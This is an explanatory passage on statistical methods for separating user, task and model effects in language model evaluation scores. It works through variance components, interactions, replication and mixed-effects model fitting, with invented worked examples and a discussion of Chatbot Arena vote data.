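# Separating user, task and model effects in language model evaluation data

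## Users, tasks and models as sources of variation in a score

Researchers and companies evaluate language models by giving them tasks and scoring the answers. The score may be a rating from someone who read the answer, a right-or-wrong mark based on an answer key, or a vote for one answer over another. Leaderboards, the public tables that rank models, mostly report an average of many scores. That average depends on the people and tasks involved as well as the models, because some people rate more generously than others, some tasks are hard for every model, and a model may suit particular people or tasks better than it does on average.

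Three families of statistical model separate the effects of users, tasks and models on a score. Mixed-effects models estimate how much of the variation comes from each source. In generalizability theory, analysts use those estimates to work out how well an average from one set of users and tasks holds for another set. Item response theory deals mainly with answers that are right or wrong. All three start from much the same equation, in which a score is a sum of parts.

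### One rating as a sum

Take a single rating. A user, meaning a person who works with a model or judges its answers for their own purposes, gives a model a task (one prompt, question or job) and rates the answer from 1 to 7. Call the rating Y:

Y = μ + U + T + M + UM + UT + TM + E

The grand mean, μ, is the average rating over all users, tasks and models. The main effects, U, T and M, are how far the average rating for one user, task or model is above or below the grand mean. A generous user has a positive U, a task that models tend to handle badly has a negative T, and a model that users generally like has a positive M.

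The interactions UM, UT and TM capture variation that the main effects don't predict. The user-by-model interaction, UM, is the amount by which a user rates a particular model above or below what the user's general leniency and the model's general quality predict. UT is the equivalent for a user and a task. For example, a lawyer may rate every model harshly on contract questions and leniently on recipes. TM reflects a model's strengths and weaknesses on particular tasks across users, such as good code and poor verse.

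An interaction is easiest to understand as a difference of means, which is how *Cross-cultural validation of the stroke riskometer using generalizability theory* defines it. That medical study has persons, questionnaire items and countries in place of users, tasks and models. In the notation used here, UM is the user's average for the model, minus the user's overall average, minus the model's overall average, plus the grand mean.

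Some invented numbers show how this works. The grand mean is 4.5, the user's overall average is 5.1 and the model's overall average is 4.8. Without any interaction the user would give this model 5.1 + 4.8 − 4.5 = 5.4 on average. The user in fact gives it 5.1, so UM is −0.3. People at large rate the model 0.3 above the average model, and for this user it is no better than the rest. One of the user's ratings of the model might then come about as follows:

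4.5 + 0.6 (U) − 0.4 (T) + 0.3 (M) − 0.3 (UM) + 0.4 (UT) − 0.1 (TM) + 1.0 (E) = 6

The remainder, E, combines the three-way interaction with noise. An example of the interaction is a user finding one model unusually good at one particular task. Noise includes a lucky sample from the model or a distracted user. Separating the two requires replication, meaning more than one observation of the same combination of user, task and model. *Machine individuality* (2026) uses replication for a simpler equation in which language models are the raters. Each model rates the same words repeatedly, so the equation has separate terms for the word-by-model interaction and the noise.

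### Variance components and the running example

The effects of a single user or model are often of less interest than how widely such effects spread. Variance measures that spread: it is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, is in the units of the original scale. A variance component is the variance that belongs to one source. Because the equation treats the effects as uncorrelated, the components simply add up to the variance of a single rating:

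total = V_U + V_T + V_M + V_UM + V_UT + V_TM + V_E

The idea comes from the analysis of variance, long a standard tool for designed experiments, and from psychometrics, the study of mental and educational measurement. Gelman (2005), in *Analysis of variance*, describes the method as sorting effects into batches, one for each source, and giving each batch its own variance. In psychometrics, classical test theory split an observed test score into a true score and a single error term. Generalizability theory later split that error term into several sources, as Brennan (2025) explains in *Generalizability Theory*, a teaching module that first appeared in 1992. Brennan credits a 1972 book by Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam with the first comprehensive treatment. His equation for pupils, essay prompts and raters has the same terms as the one above, a grand mean and seven effects.

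The table below sets out the running example. Every number in it is invented, and the arithmetic in later sections uses the same components.

| Source | Component | Variance (invented) | Share of total | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | V_U | 0.40 | 20% | 0.63 |
| Tasks | V_T | 0.15 | 7.5% | 0.39 |
| Models | V_M | 0.09 | 4.5% | 0.30 |
| User-by-model | V_UM | 0.09 | 4.5% | 0.30 |
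| User-by-task | V_UT | 0.15 | 7.5% | 0.39 |
| Task-by-model | V_TM | 0.12 | 6% | 0.35 |
| Three-way interaction and noise | V_E | 1.00 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Total | | 2.00 | 100% | 1.41 |

If user effects follow a bell curve, a V_U of 0.40 puts about two thirds of users within 0.63 points of the average user's leniency. Brennan interprets interactions in terms of rank order. In his made-up example, the pupil-by-prompt component is 0.15 and the pupil-by-rater component is 0.04, so changing the prompt reorders the pupils much more than changing the rater does. Similarly, V_UM measures how much the order of the models would differ between users, and V_TM how much it would differ between tasks. V_U doesn't affect the order, because a harsh user who takes a point off every model lowers all their scores equally.

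All seven components describe single ratings. An average over many ratings has a smaller variance, and some components shrink faster than others.

### Random and fixed effects

Treating an effect as random means regarding the users, tasks or models in the data as a sample from a larger population and estimating how much that population varies. A fixed effect concerns only the users, tasks or models in the data. In measurement, a source of variation is random if another set of the same size would have served as well, and fixed if researchers want to generalise only to the conditions in the study. *Reliability of health-related quality-of-life assessments made by older adults and significant others* gives these definitions and treats the type of rater as fixed because it compares only two types, older adults and their proxies.

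Gelman lists five definitions of fixed and random effects in use, some of them incompatible. Under one, an effect is fixed if it is interesting in itself; under another, it is fixed if the sample includes the whole population; and under a third, the label depends on the method of estimation. He gives the example of five medical treatments that turn out to belong to a larger family of possible treatments. In his framework, the estimates for the five stay the same, but their spread can now also be used to describe treatments nobody has tried yet.

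Someone who reads a language model leaderboard is usually a new user with new tasks, choosing among models already on the list. This is a reason to treat users and tasks as random and models as fixed. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, similarly treats test questions and prompt wordings as random, and models as fixed because researchers pick them on purpose. The running example treats all three sources as random so that V_M can be compared with the other components. A reader who cares about only one list can take the 0.09 as the spread of the models on it.

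### Crossed and nested designs

Two sources are crossed when every level of one appears with every level of the other, as when all users rate all models. One source is nested in another when each of its levels appears with only one level of the other. Brennan writes crossing with "×" and nesting with a colon, so "r:t" means raters within tasks.

Real studies often mix crossed and nested factors. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to the same four models in each of four conversation domains, without knowing which model was which, so each person gave 16 ratings on every scale. Users, models and domains are crossed in this design. Tasks in the strict sense, meaning the prompts, are nested in users, because each participant wrote their own opening message, which then went to all four models.

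Nesting merges variance components. If every user in the running example brings their own tasks, nobody can tell a hard task from one that this particular user judges harshly. V_T and V_UT become a single component of 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30. V_TM likewise merges with the remainder, which grows to 0.12 + 1.00 = 1.12. V_UM remains formally separate, but users who bring different kinds of task may seem to differ in taste when they differ only in what they ask. The loss is worse if each user tries only one model. Users are then nested in models, V_U and V_UM merge into a component of 0.49, and nobody can tell a user who likes this particular model from one who likes every model.

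Benchmarks also contain nested data. In *From tests to effect sizes*, Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025) tested four models on question answering in several languages and repeated each evaluation with fresh model outputs and resampled test questions. The repeats are nested in languages because the third repeat in Greek has no special tie to the third in Hindi. On a scale from 0 to 100, the standard deviation between languages ranged from 5.05 to 12.01 points across models, whereas repeats within one language typically varied by 0.73 to 1.47 points. Rerunning the test in one language would therefore have been a very poor guide to a model's score in another.

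### Ratings, right or wrong answers, and votes

The equation fits ratings most directly, since a rating is a number and effects can add up to it. When answers are marked right or wrong, a sum of effects could push the probability of success below 0 or above 1. The usual remedy is to add the effects on a latent scale, the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50% chance is 0 on this scale, 80% is about 1.4 and 95% about 2.9. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) uses this scale for 1,348 models and 5,761 test items ("item" is the psychometric word for a task). Data of this kind often involve no users, because the answers are marked against a key. U, UM and UT then drop out of the equation, and no amount of such data can show whether different people would prefer different models.

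When a user votes between two models' answers to the same task, the user's leniency and the task's difficulty affect both answers equally and cancel out. The vote then depends on the difference between the models in M, UM, TM and E. The Bradley-Terry model, the standard model for such votes, keeps only the difference in M and treats it as the log-odds that one model beats the other.

Participants in the study by Kirk and colleagues both rated and ranked four models. On a 0–100 scale, a version fine-tuned to individual preferences scored 5.8 points above the untuned base model. In the rankings, which exclude trials affected by technical errors, it had a 59% chance of placing above the base model. A model can therefore lead on average and still lose many individual comparisons. Some of those losses may be user-by-model interaction and others noise, and the 59% figure does not separate them.

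### A share of the total and a share of the choice

In the running example, personal fit between users and models (V_UM) and differences in general quality between models (V_M) each account for 0.09 of the total variation of 2.00, or 4.5%. If that share is too small for personal fit to matter, then the differences in general quality that leaderboards are meant to show are also too small to matter.

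The share of variance due to user-by-model interaction depends on which components the denominator includes. A user who chooses between two models for the same task can ignore everything that affects both models equally. This removes V_U, V_T and V_UT, which total 0.70 of the 2.00. Similarly, *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* notes that an item term shared by all models leaves their ranking on a common test unchanged. Of the remaining 1.30, V_TM and V_E average out for someone who will use the chosen model on a large and varied set of tasks. V_M and V_UM do not, because the user keeps the same model and the same tastes. These two total 0.18, of which V_UM is 0.09, so user-by-model interaction makes up 50% of the lasting differences between models for one user, although it is only 4.5% of the variance in single ratings.

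Kirk and colleagues report a variance between participants of 144 and a residual variance of 476, so participants account for 23% of the variance left after the effects of model, domain and technical errors. This large share reflects differences in how high people rate in general. The four models lie between 3.6 points below and 5.8 points above the base model, which corresponds to a variance of only about 18. The analysis has no separate term for user-by-model interaction, which is therefore an unknown part of the residual variance. Neither the 23% nor the small gaps between the models' averages shows whether people agree about which model is best.

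The shares of variance also change with the data and the unit of analysis. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Messing attributes 6.7% of the variance of the average score to the choice of model, 10.5% to the interaction of questions with models, and about 80% to differences between questions. *DEPART* (2026), which decomposes scores on multilingual benchmarks, attributes 66.7% of the variance to model identity on tests of language understanding and 7% to 9% to the model-by-language interaction. The two sets of percentages are not comparable, because Messing's describe the uncertainty of a mean over sampled questions, while those in *DEPART* describe differences between accuracy scores, where much of the variation between single questions has already averaged out.

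The results also depend on which models are compared. Suppose a user of the running example considers only the models at the top of the table, which are close in general quality, so that V_M is 0.03 instead of 0.09. If V_UM stays at 0.09, user-by-model interaction makes up three quarters of the lasting differences. But V_UM might be lower too, since models that score alike may also behave alike. Only data on the same users with several of those models could show whether it is.

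## User-by-model interaction and the data needed to detect it

A user-by-model interaction exists when the gap between two models differs from one user to another. With two users and two models, its size is one user's gap minus the other's. In the invented table below, each user has rated both models on so many tasks that random error in the averages is negligible.

| | Model A | Model B | Gap (A − B) |
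|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 5.4 | 4.8 | +0.6 |
| User 2 | 4.2 | 4.4 | −0.2 |

The gaps differ by 0.8. The definition by means splits this difference equally among the four cells. User 1 averages 5.1, Model A averages 4.8 and the grand mean is 4.7, so UM for User 1 with Model A is 5.4 − 5.1 − 4.8 + 4.7 = +0.2. The other three cells also lie 0.2 above or below what the main effects predict. In the running example V_UM is 0.09, so the difference between two random users' gaps for two random models has a variance of 4 × 0.09 = 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and a difference of 0.8 would not be unusual.

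### Leniency, tasks and chance

Leniency leaves the gaps between models alone:

| | Model A | Model B | Gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 (lenient) | 5.4 | 4.8 | +0.6 |
| User 2 (harsh) | 4.2 | 3.6 | +0.6 |

Both users prefer Model A to the same degree, so there is no interaction. But if User 1 had tried only Model B and User 2 only Model A, Model B would have scored higher, 4.8 to 4.2. User skill has the same effect when the score measures success. Someone who writes clear prompts gets better answers from every model, and there is an interaction only if the skill helps more with one model than with another.

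To see how a difference in tasks can pass for a difference in taste, suppose that both users rate Model A's code at 5.5 and its verse at 4.5, and Model B's code at 4.5 and its verse at 5.5. They agree about everything, but User 1 asks for code 80% of the time and User 2 asks for verse 80% of the time:

| | Model A | Model B | Gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 (mostly code) | 5.3 | 4.7 | +0.6 |
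| User 2 (mostly verse) | 4.7 | 5.3 | −0.6 |

The whole difference of 1.2 comes from the task-by-model interaction, and it would disappear if both users brought the same tasks. User 2 is still right to choose Model B for verse.

Chance can produce larger differences than either of these. Here each user has rated each model once, on the same task:

| | Model A | Model B | Gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
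| User 1 | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| User 2 | 4 | 5 | −1 |

The gaps differ by 3 points. With a V_E of 1.00, noise alone gives this difference a standard deviation of 2.0, more than three times the 0.6 from the interaction. Even if V_UM were zero, about 13% of such tables would have a difference of 3 points or more.

Part of this noise comes from the models. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) put 12 voice agents through the same scenarios several times with simulated callers. The median gap between an agent's peak and reliable accuracy was 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two callers who each tried such an agent once could easily form opposite opinions of it.

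Reversals also turn up by chance when analysts divide a large sample into groups. *Individual response to treatment* (Senn, 2004) discusses a trial of the heart drug propranolol, which lowered the overall death rate from 9.8% to 7.2%. In 10 of the 31 centres, however, the death rate was higher on the drug than on the placebo, and one team of analysts suggested that the drug might harm some kinds of patient. Senn and a colleague reanalysed the trial and found no variation between centres beyond chance. Chance alone would have produced about 10 reversals. An analyst who splits a log of votes by country or profession and finds groups in which the leading model loses also has to rule out chance.

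### Interactions that reverse the order of models

In the first table, the users disagree about which model is better. If User 2's averages were 4.4 for Model A and 4.2 for Model B, the two users' gaps between the models would still differ by 0.4, but both users would prefer Model A. This kind of interaction doesn't change which model is best for each user, but it may matter to someone who has to pay more for Model A.

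Each score in a table of two users and two models can be written as a grand mean plus or minus a user effect u, a model effect m and an interaction i. The gap between the models is then 2(m + i) for one user and 2(m − i) for the other. These gaps have opposite signs, so the users rank the models in opposite orders, when i is larger than m in absolute value. In the first table m is 0.1 and i is 0.2, so the order reverses.

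Across a population of users, two users' true gaps for the same pair of models have a correlation of V_M / (V_M + V_UM), which is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5 in the running example. If the effects are normally distributed, two random users then disagree about the order of two random models a third of the time. They disagree 42% of the time among closely matched models with a V_M of 0.03 and the same V_UM, and would disagree 50% of the time if they had no tastes in common.

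### Interactions that depend on the scale

Whether a table contains an interaction can depend on the units. In this invented case the score is the share of tasks that a user completes successfully with each model:

| | Model B | Model A | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 50% | 73% | +23 | +1 |
| User 2 | 88% | 95% | +7 | +1 |

Model A raises User 1's success rate by more than three times as many percentage points as User 2's. The increase in log-odds is the same for both users, so there is no interaction on that scale. The percentage-point gains differ because User 2's success rate is already close to 100%, where the same increase in log-odds adds fewer successes.

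Psychologists have debated this problem for decades. In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) imagined a memory experiment in which people seem to forget faster in one condition than in another. The experimenter measures the probability of a correct answer but wants to know the quality of the stored information. Loftus drew four possible curves relating the two. With two of the curves, the interaction also holds for the quality of the information. With the third it disappears, and with the fourth it reverses.

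A change of scale can stretch some distances and shrink others, but it can't reverse the order of two numbers. An interaction in a two-by-two table is therefore removable by some change of scale if the models have the same order for both users and the users have the same order for both models. In the algebra above, this requires i to be smaller than both m and u. *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) warns more generally that the smallest of the three effects in such a table is always uninterpretable.

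Few researchers seem to know the rule for telling removable interactions from nonremovable ones. In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) reviewed a year of articles in *Psychology and Aging* and found 66 significant two-by-two interactions, only four of which they classed as nonremovable. They also showed made-up results to 100 people, mostly psychology students and academics, and only four recognised that the interaction was removable.

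An interaction can be nonremovable even when all users prefer the same model. Suppose User 1 rates Model A at 6 and Model B at 3, while User 2 rates them at 5 and 4. No single change of scale can make the effects additive, because User 1 rates Model A higher than User 2 does but rates Model B lower. Both users still prefer Model A, and their ratings may differ only because User 1 uses more of the rating scale.

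With three or more users and models, an interaction can even be nonremovable when no order reverses anywhere. Loftus gives a numerical example, shown here with users and models in place of his two factors:

| | Model a | Model b | Model c |
|---|---|---|---|
| User p | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| User q | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| User r | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

All three users rank the models c, b, a from highest to lowest, and all three models rank the users r, q, p. If some order-preserving rescaling made each score a user effect plus a model effect, r + b would exceed q + c, because 0.70 is more than 0.65, and q + a would exceed p + b, because 0.45 is more than 0.35. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling b and q gives r + a greater than p + c. But the table has 0.50 for user r with model a and 0.55 for user p with model c, so no such rescaling exists. Measurement theorists call this a failure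 of double cancellation. *The monotonic linear model* (2024) introduced a statistical test for removable interactions.

According to Loftus, the difficulty goes away if the exact curve relating the score to the underlying quantity is known, because the scores can then be converted to that quantity. Knowing only that the curve is S-shaped isn't enough. Models that work in log-odds, including the Bradley-Terry model, assume one particular S-shaped curve, so a finding of no interaction in log-odds depends on that assumption.

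Ratings have similar problems at the ends of their scale. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, list bounded scales with floor and ceiling effects among the cases where interactions can appear or disappear depending on how the outcome is scaled. A user who gives one model an average of 6.8 out of 7 has almost no room to rate a better model higher. Wagenmakers and colleagues warn against claiming a nonremovable interaction based on a condition that is too easy or too hard. A user whose tasks are so easy that every model completes them will seem to have no preference between the models, even if harder tasks would reveal one.

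The right scale depends on the question. Psychologists usually want to know about the process behind a score, while someone deciding whether to pay for Model A may care only about completed tasks, and 23 more successes in every 100 are worth more than 7. As for whether different models suit different people, the log-odds column suggests that they don't in this case, because one general difference in strength explains both users' results. When the scale is in doubt, an analyst can report the results on two or more scales, as *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* advises for drug interactions.

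### Separating interaction from noise

Suppose each user votes once, and 70% vote for Model A over Model B. Perhaps 70% of users always prefer Model A and the rest always prefer Model B, or perhaps every user prefers Model A's answer 70% of the time. Senn makes the same argument about a treatment that succeeds in 700 of 1,000 patients who each try it once. It may work every time for 70% of the patients or 70% of the time for all of them, and we can't tell which from one attempt per patient.

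Ratings are no better. Let a large number of users give Models A and B the same task and record the gap between the two ratings:

gap = (M_A − M_B) + (TM_A − TM_B) + (UM_A − UM_B) + (E_A − E_B)

As with votes, the user's leniency and the task's difficulty cancel out. The first two brackets are the same for every user, so the variance of the gap across users is 2V_UM + 2V_E, which in the running example is 0.18 + 2.00 = 2.18. The variance would also be 2.18 if V_UM were zero and V_E were 1.09, or if V_UM were 1.09 and there were no noise. Adding users or models would make the estimate of the sum more precise but would not separate V_UM from V_E, because each rating has its own UM and its own E, which appear in no other rating.

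A second task for the same users solves the problem. Each user's UM bracket stays the same but the noise differs, so the covariance between the first and second gaps across users is 2V_UM, or 0.18. The remaining 2.00 of the gap's variance is noise. The second task should be different from the first, because if users repeat a task, any special liking for how one model handles it also repeats, and the analysis counts it as a general liking for the model.

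Araujo, Julious and Senn (2016), in *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials*, derive the equivalent result for trials in which each patient alternates between two treatments over k cycles. The variance of a patient's average difference is ψ² + 2σ²/k, where ψ² is the variance of the treatment effect between patients and σ² is the noise in one measurement. With n patients, n(k − 1) degrees of freedom, or independent pieces of information, remain for estimating the noise. Twelve patients with three cycles each leave 24, and any number of patients with one cycle each leave none. In the running example ψ² is 0.18 and 2σ² is 2.00:

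| Tasks per user with both models | Variance of a user's average gap | Share due to interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.18 | 8% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 21% |
| 10 | 0.38 | 47% |
| 50 | 0.22 | 82% |

The last column also gives the correlation to expect between users' average gaps on one set of tasks and their average gaps on another set of the same size. Senn (2014), in *Mastering variation*, illustrates this idea with a graph. Each patient goes through the same comparison of drug and placebo twice, and the graph plots the second difference against the first. If patients differ in how they respond, the points follow a line, whereas if the apparent differences were noise, they form a shapeless cloud. The results of the first comparison alone could be the same in both cases.

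Senn (2004) discusses an asthma trial in which 24 of 32 patients improve by a worthwhile amount on one drug compared with another. If this response is a lasting trait, the same 24 would improve in a second trial. If it is chance, about 18 would improve both times, 12 once and 2 never. Drug companies rarely run the second trial, and Senn concludes that claims that drugs do not work for most people are "based on mere supposition".

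Counting winners and losers makes it easy to overestimate individual differences. Senn calculates that if a drug improved every patient's breathing by exactly 250 ml, measurement noise with a standard deviation of 100 ml would still leave 36% of patients below a threshold of 200 ml. Similarly, if every user of the running example found one model 0.3 points better than another, the better model would still receive the lower rating in about 42% of single comparisons because of noise alone.

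### Shared and private taste

Research on facial attractiveness has the same structure, with raters in place of users and faces in place of models. Shared taste corresponds to the model's main effect, and private taste to the user-by-model interaction. In David Kenny's social relations model, which psychologists apply to people's ratings of one another, the corresponding terms are the target effect and the relationship effect.

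Hönekopp (2006) argued in *Once More* that experts had misunderstood Cronbach's alpha and so wrongly presented standards of attractiveness as largely shared. Alpha measures the consistency of an average over raters, and it rises with the number of raters even if they agree only moderately. In the running example, two users' long-run ratings of the models have a correlation of 0.5, because shared and private taste are equally strong. For an average over 50 users, alpha would be 50 × 0.5 / (1 + 49 × 0.5) = 0.98. A second group of 50 users would produce almost the same ranking of the models, even though any two users would still often disagree. A stable leaderboard with many voters is therefore no evidence that the voters share a taste.

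Hönekopp found similar amounts of private and shared taste for faces in three experiments, according to *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016). Leder and colleagues applied the same method to abstract art and found particularly strong private taste. The balance seems to depend on what people are judging, so neither result can replace a measurement on language models.

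### Partial substitutes for replication

Without replication, analysts can still look for indirect signs of an interaction. *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults* uses the fact that a treatment with the same effect on every patient doesn't change how much outcomes vary. If outcomes vary more on the drug than on the placebo, some patients may respond more strongly than others. Similarly, ratings that vary more between users for one model than for another may point to an interaction. This check would miss the interaction in the running example, because it adds 0.09 to the variance of every model's ratings and so creates no difference in variance between models.

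Tukey's test of non-additivity also works with one observation per cell, but it assumes that the interaction has a particular mathematical form. *The ChQoL questionnaire* applies the test to patients' answers on a health questionnaire. Almost half of the scales showed an interaction between respondents and items, and raising the scores to a suitable power removed it from all but one of these scales. The paper suggests that the remaining interaction has a more complex form than the test assumes. A user's preference for one model's tone or layout may not follow a simple formula either, so a negative result would be only weak evidence that no such preference exists.

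### Overlap, connection and the choice of tasks

Replication helps only if different users try the same models. If half the users rate only Models A and B, and the other half rate only Models C and D, higher ratings from the second half may mean better models or more generous users. An analyst can estimate the main effects if the design is connected, meaning that a chain of shared users links every model to every other.

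Detecting an interaction requires more than connected ratings. Suppose User 1 rates Models A and B, User 2 rates B and C, and User 3 rates C and D. The four models are connected, but the six ratings are just enough to estimate the leniency of three users and three gaps between models, so the main effects fit the data perfectly however strong the interaction is. If User 4 rates D and A, the chain closes into a loop. The gaps from A to B, B to C and C to D should then add up to User 4's gap from A to D, and any discrepancy is interaction or noise. The shortest such loop is two users who both rated the same two models, as in the tables above.

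The choice of task must also not depend on the model. A user who takes the hardest problems to a favourite model and small talk to the others may give the favourite the lowest ratings. Sending every task to all the models being compared, with the models' names hidden, prevents this.

The study by Kirk and colleagues meets most of these conditions, because every participant gave several blind ratings to each of the same four models. An analysis of the data could therefore separate lasting differences in preference from noise, though not fully from differences in the prompts people wrote.

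### The Chatbot Arena votes of January 2024

Chatbot Arena is a public website where a user types a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. By January 2024, it had collected 243,329 conversations from 90,051 users with 50 models, an average of 2.7 conversations per user (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024).

Arena users can't save easy prompts for a favourite model, because both models receive the same prompt and users learn the models' names only after voting. Prompts still differ between users. The pooled votes, which average about 8,000 per model, connect the models well enough for a general ranking.

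Individual users cast too few votes for anything similar. Fifty models form 1,225 pairs. If the website drew all pairs with equal probability, a user with three votes would have about one chance in 400 of seeing the same pair twice, and two such users less than one chance in 100 of having a pair in common. The true chances are somewhat higher because the Arena favours pairs of similar strength. But linking all 50 models through one person's votes would take at least 49 votes, with no replication even then.

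The log may hold more information about the population than about any one person. Two votes by the same user give some information about V_UM if they share a model, since a user who likes Model A should favour it against both B and C. With even sampling, about 8% of same-user pairs would share a model. Across 90,000 users, that would be thousands of pairs, perhaps enough for a rough estimate of V_UM. The estimate would also include differences in what people ask, because a programmer's two votes are both likely to concern code.

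A minority of users may also vote often, even though the average is 2.7 votes per user. Their votes would provide most of the replication, but their tastes or tasks may differ from those of ordinary users. Chiang and colleagues also propose a check for anomalous users, which compares a user's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. A frequent voter with consistent but unusual tastes could fail this check, so an analyst who discards anomalous users may also discard some of the user-by-model interaction.

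For ranking models by average appeal, a few votes from each of many users are better than many votes from each of a few. In the formula of Araujo and colleagues, the variance of the average gap over n users with k comparisons each is ψ²/n + 2σ²/(nk). With the running example's numbers, 1,000 users who each compare two models once give an average with a standard error of 0.05 points. Ten users who each make 100 comparisons give the same number of comparisons but a standard error of 0.14, because the average then depends on the tastes of only ten people. However, the ten-user design would measure each user's own preferences quite precisely, which is impossible with one comparison per user.

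## Mixed-effects models with users, tasks and models

The arithmetic so far has taken the variance components as given. In practice analysts estimate them, usually with a mixed-effects model, a regression that contains both fixed and random effects. It also copes with data in which users rate different numbers of tasks or skip some models. Analysts describe the model to the software in a formula. In lme4, a package for the programming language R whose developers present it in *Fitting Linear Mixed-Effects Models using lme4* (2014), the equation for a rating becomes:

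```
rating ~ model + (1 | user) + (1 | task)
         + (1 | user:model) + (1 | user:task) + (1 | task:model)
```

Terms outside the brackets are fixed effects, so this version treats models as fixed. Each bracket is a batch of random effects. As *Symbolic Formulae for Linear Mixed Models* (2019) explains, the right side of the bar names the groups and the left side names what varies between them. `(1 | user)` gives each user one number, U, added to all of that user's ratings. `(1 | user:model)` gives each combination of user and model one number, UM. The software includes the grand mean and the remainder, E, automatically. It estimates a variance for each bracket and can then predict individual users' effects, shrunk somewhat towards the average.

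### Random slopes and the user-by-model interaction

Many papers have no `user:model` term and instead write `(1 + model | user)`, which statisticians call a random slope for model within user. Model is a categorical variable, so the software picks one model as the reference, and each slope is the difference in outcome between another model and the reference. A random slope represents a user-by-model interaction by letting this difference vary between users.

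With Model A as the reference, a user's intercept is U + UM_A and the user's slope for Model B is UM_B − UM_A. In the running example, this slope has a variance of 2 × 0.09 = 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.42. If Model B is 0.3 points better on average and the slopes are normally distributed, about 24% of users still prefer Model A in the long run.

The version with `user:model` assumes that users disagree equally about every model, and estimates only two variances, V_U and V_UM. The slope version estimates a variance for each model and a covariance for each pair, or 21 parameters for 6 models and 1,275 for 50. With a great deal of data, it could show that users disagree more about a verbose model than about a terse one. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) counts 90 parameters in the fullest mixed model for an experiment with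 three factors, and reports that the software often fails to find a solution even for small models. Bates, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Parsimonious Mixed Models*, argue that such failures usually mean that the mixed model is too complex for the data. For a study with a few dozen users, the two-parameter version is usually the safer choice.

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, were early users of random slopes for language models. They asked small groups of people in the UK for their opinions on political questions, and four versions of a language model then drafted statements that the group might agree on. Each participant rated two statements from every version. The formula was:

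```
Likert_rating ~ model_variant + (1 + model_variant | participant)
                + (1 + model_variant | question)
```

The first set of slopes allows participants to differ in which version they prefer, and the second allows versions to do better on some questions than on others. Bakker and colleagues included the slopes to make the comparison of average ratings between versions more reliable. The full version beat a version without the final selection step by 0.12 (standard error 0.047) on the latent scale of an ordinal regression. This kind of regression uses the order of the seven answer options without assuming equal distances between them. A participant's slope is hard to interpret as taste alone, because each group received its own statements and the slope partly reflects how well a version's statements happened to suit that group.

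### An estimate by hand

Suppose 40 users each rate 6 models, with 5 new tasks for every combination of user and model. This gives 1,200 ratings. No task appears twice, so T, UT, TM and E merge into one residual with a variance of 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.12 + 1.00 = 1.42.

The analyst first calculates a mean square for each source. For the interaction, the analyst calculates UM from the average for each of the 240 combinations of user and model. The analyst then squares the results, adds them up, multiplies by 5 because each average covers five ratings, and divides by the degrees of freedom, 39 × 5 = 195. The mean squares below are invented to match the running example exactly. Real ones would vary around these values.

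| Source | Degrees of freedom | Mean square (invented) | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 39 | 13.87 | residual + 5V_UM + 30V_U |
| Models | 5 | 19.87 | residual + 5V_UM + 200V_M |
| User-by-model | 195 | 1.87 | residual + 5V_UM |
| Residual | 960 | 1.42 | residual |

The interaction's mean square exceeds 1.42 only if users differ in their tastes. Subtraction therefore isolates each component:

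V_UM = (1.87 − 1.42) / 5 = 0.09

V_M = (19.87 − 1.87) / 200 = 0.09

V_U = (13.87 − 1.87) / 30 = 0.40

The standard error of a mean square is roughly the mean square times √(2 / degrees of freedom). This gives 0.19 for the interaction and 0.065 for the residual, so the estimate of V_UM has a standard error of 0.04. Even with 1,200 ratings, V_UM could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.17.

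### Restricted maximum likelihood and Bayesian fitting

Subtracting mean squares is straightforward only when every user rates every model equally often. For other data, most software uses the likelihood. Any proposed set of variance components determines the variances and covariances of the ratings. With the components above and models as fixed effects, a single rating has a variance of 0.40 + 0.09 + 1.42 = 1.91. Two ratings by the same user have a covariance of 0.49 if they concern the same model and 0.40 if they concern different models. Ratings by different users have a covariance of zero. The software calculates how probable the actual ratings would be under the proposed components, and adjusts the components until that probability is as high as possible.

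Ordinary maximum likelihood slightly underestimates the variances, because it measures the spread around averages that come from the same data. For example, a variance estimated from seven numbers is a seventh too small on average if we divide the sum of squares by seven instead of six. Restricted maximum likelihood, or REML, avoids this by using only differences between ratings that don't depend on the fixed effects. In a balanced design, it gives the same estimates as the mean squares if none of those estimates is negative.

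Bayesian fitting adds a prior, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before seeing the data. For example, an analyst might decide that the standard deviation of UM is probably below 1 on a scale from 1 to 7. The software combines the prior with the likelihood and returns a range of values for each component with their probabilities. The analyst can then easily calculate quantities that involve several components, such as the probability that V_UM is larger than V_M.

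The prior is also why the interaction should be random. An analyst could estimate all 240 user-by-model effects as fixed, with no assumption about their spread. *DEPART* discusses this choice for an interaction between models and how their tokenisers split different languages. It notes that a fixed interaction is equivalent to a random slope with a flat prior, under which enormous effects are as plausible as small ones, and that the fixed version is less stable with the amount of data in the paper.

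### Leaving out the interaction

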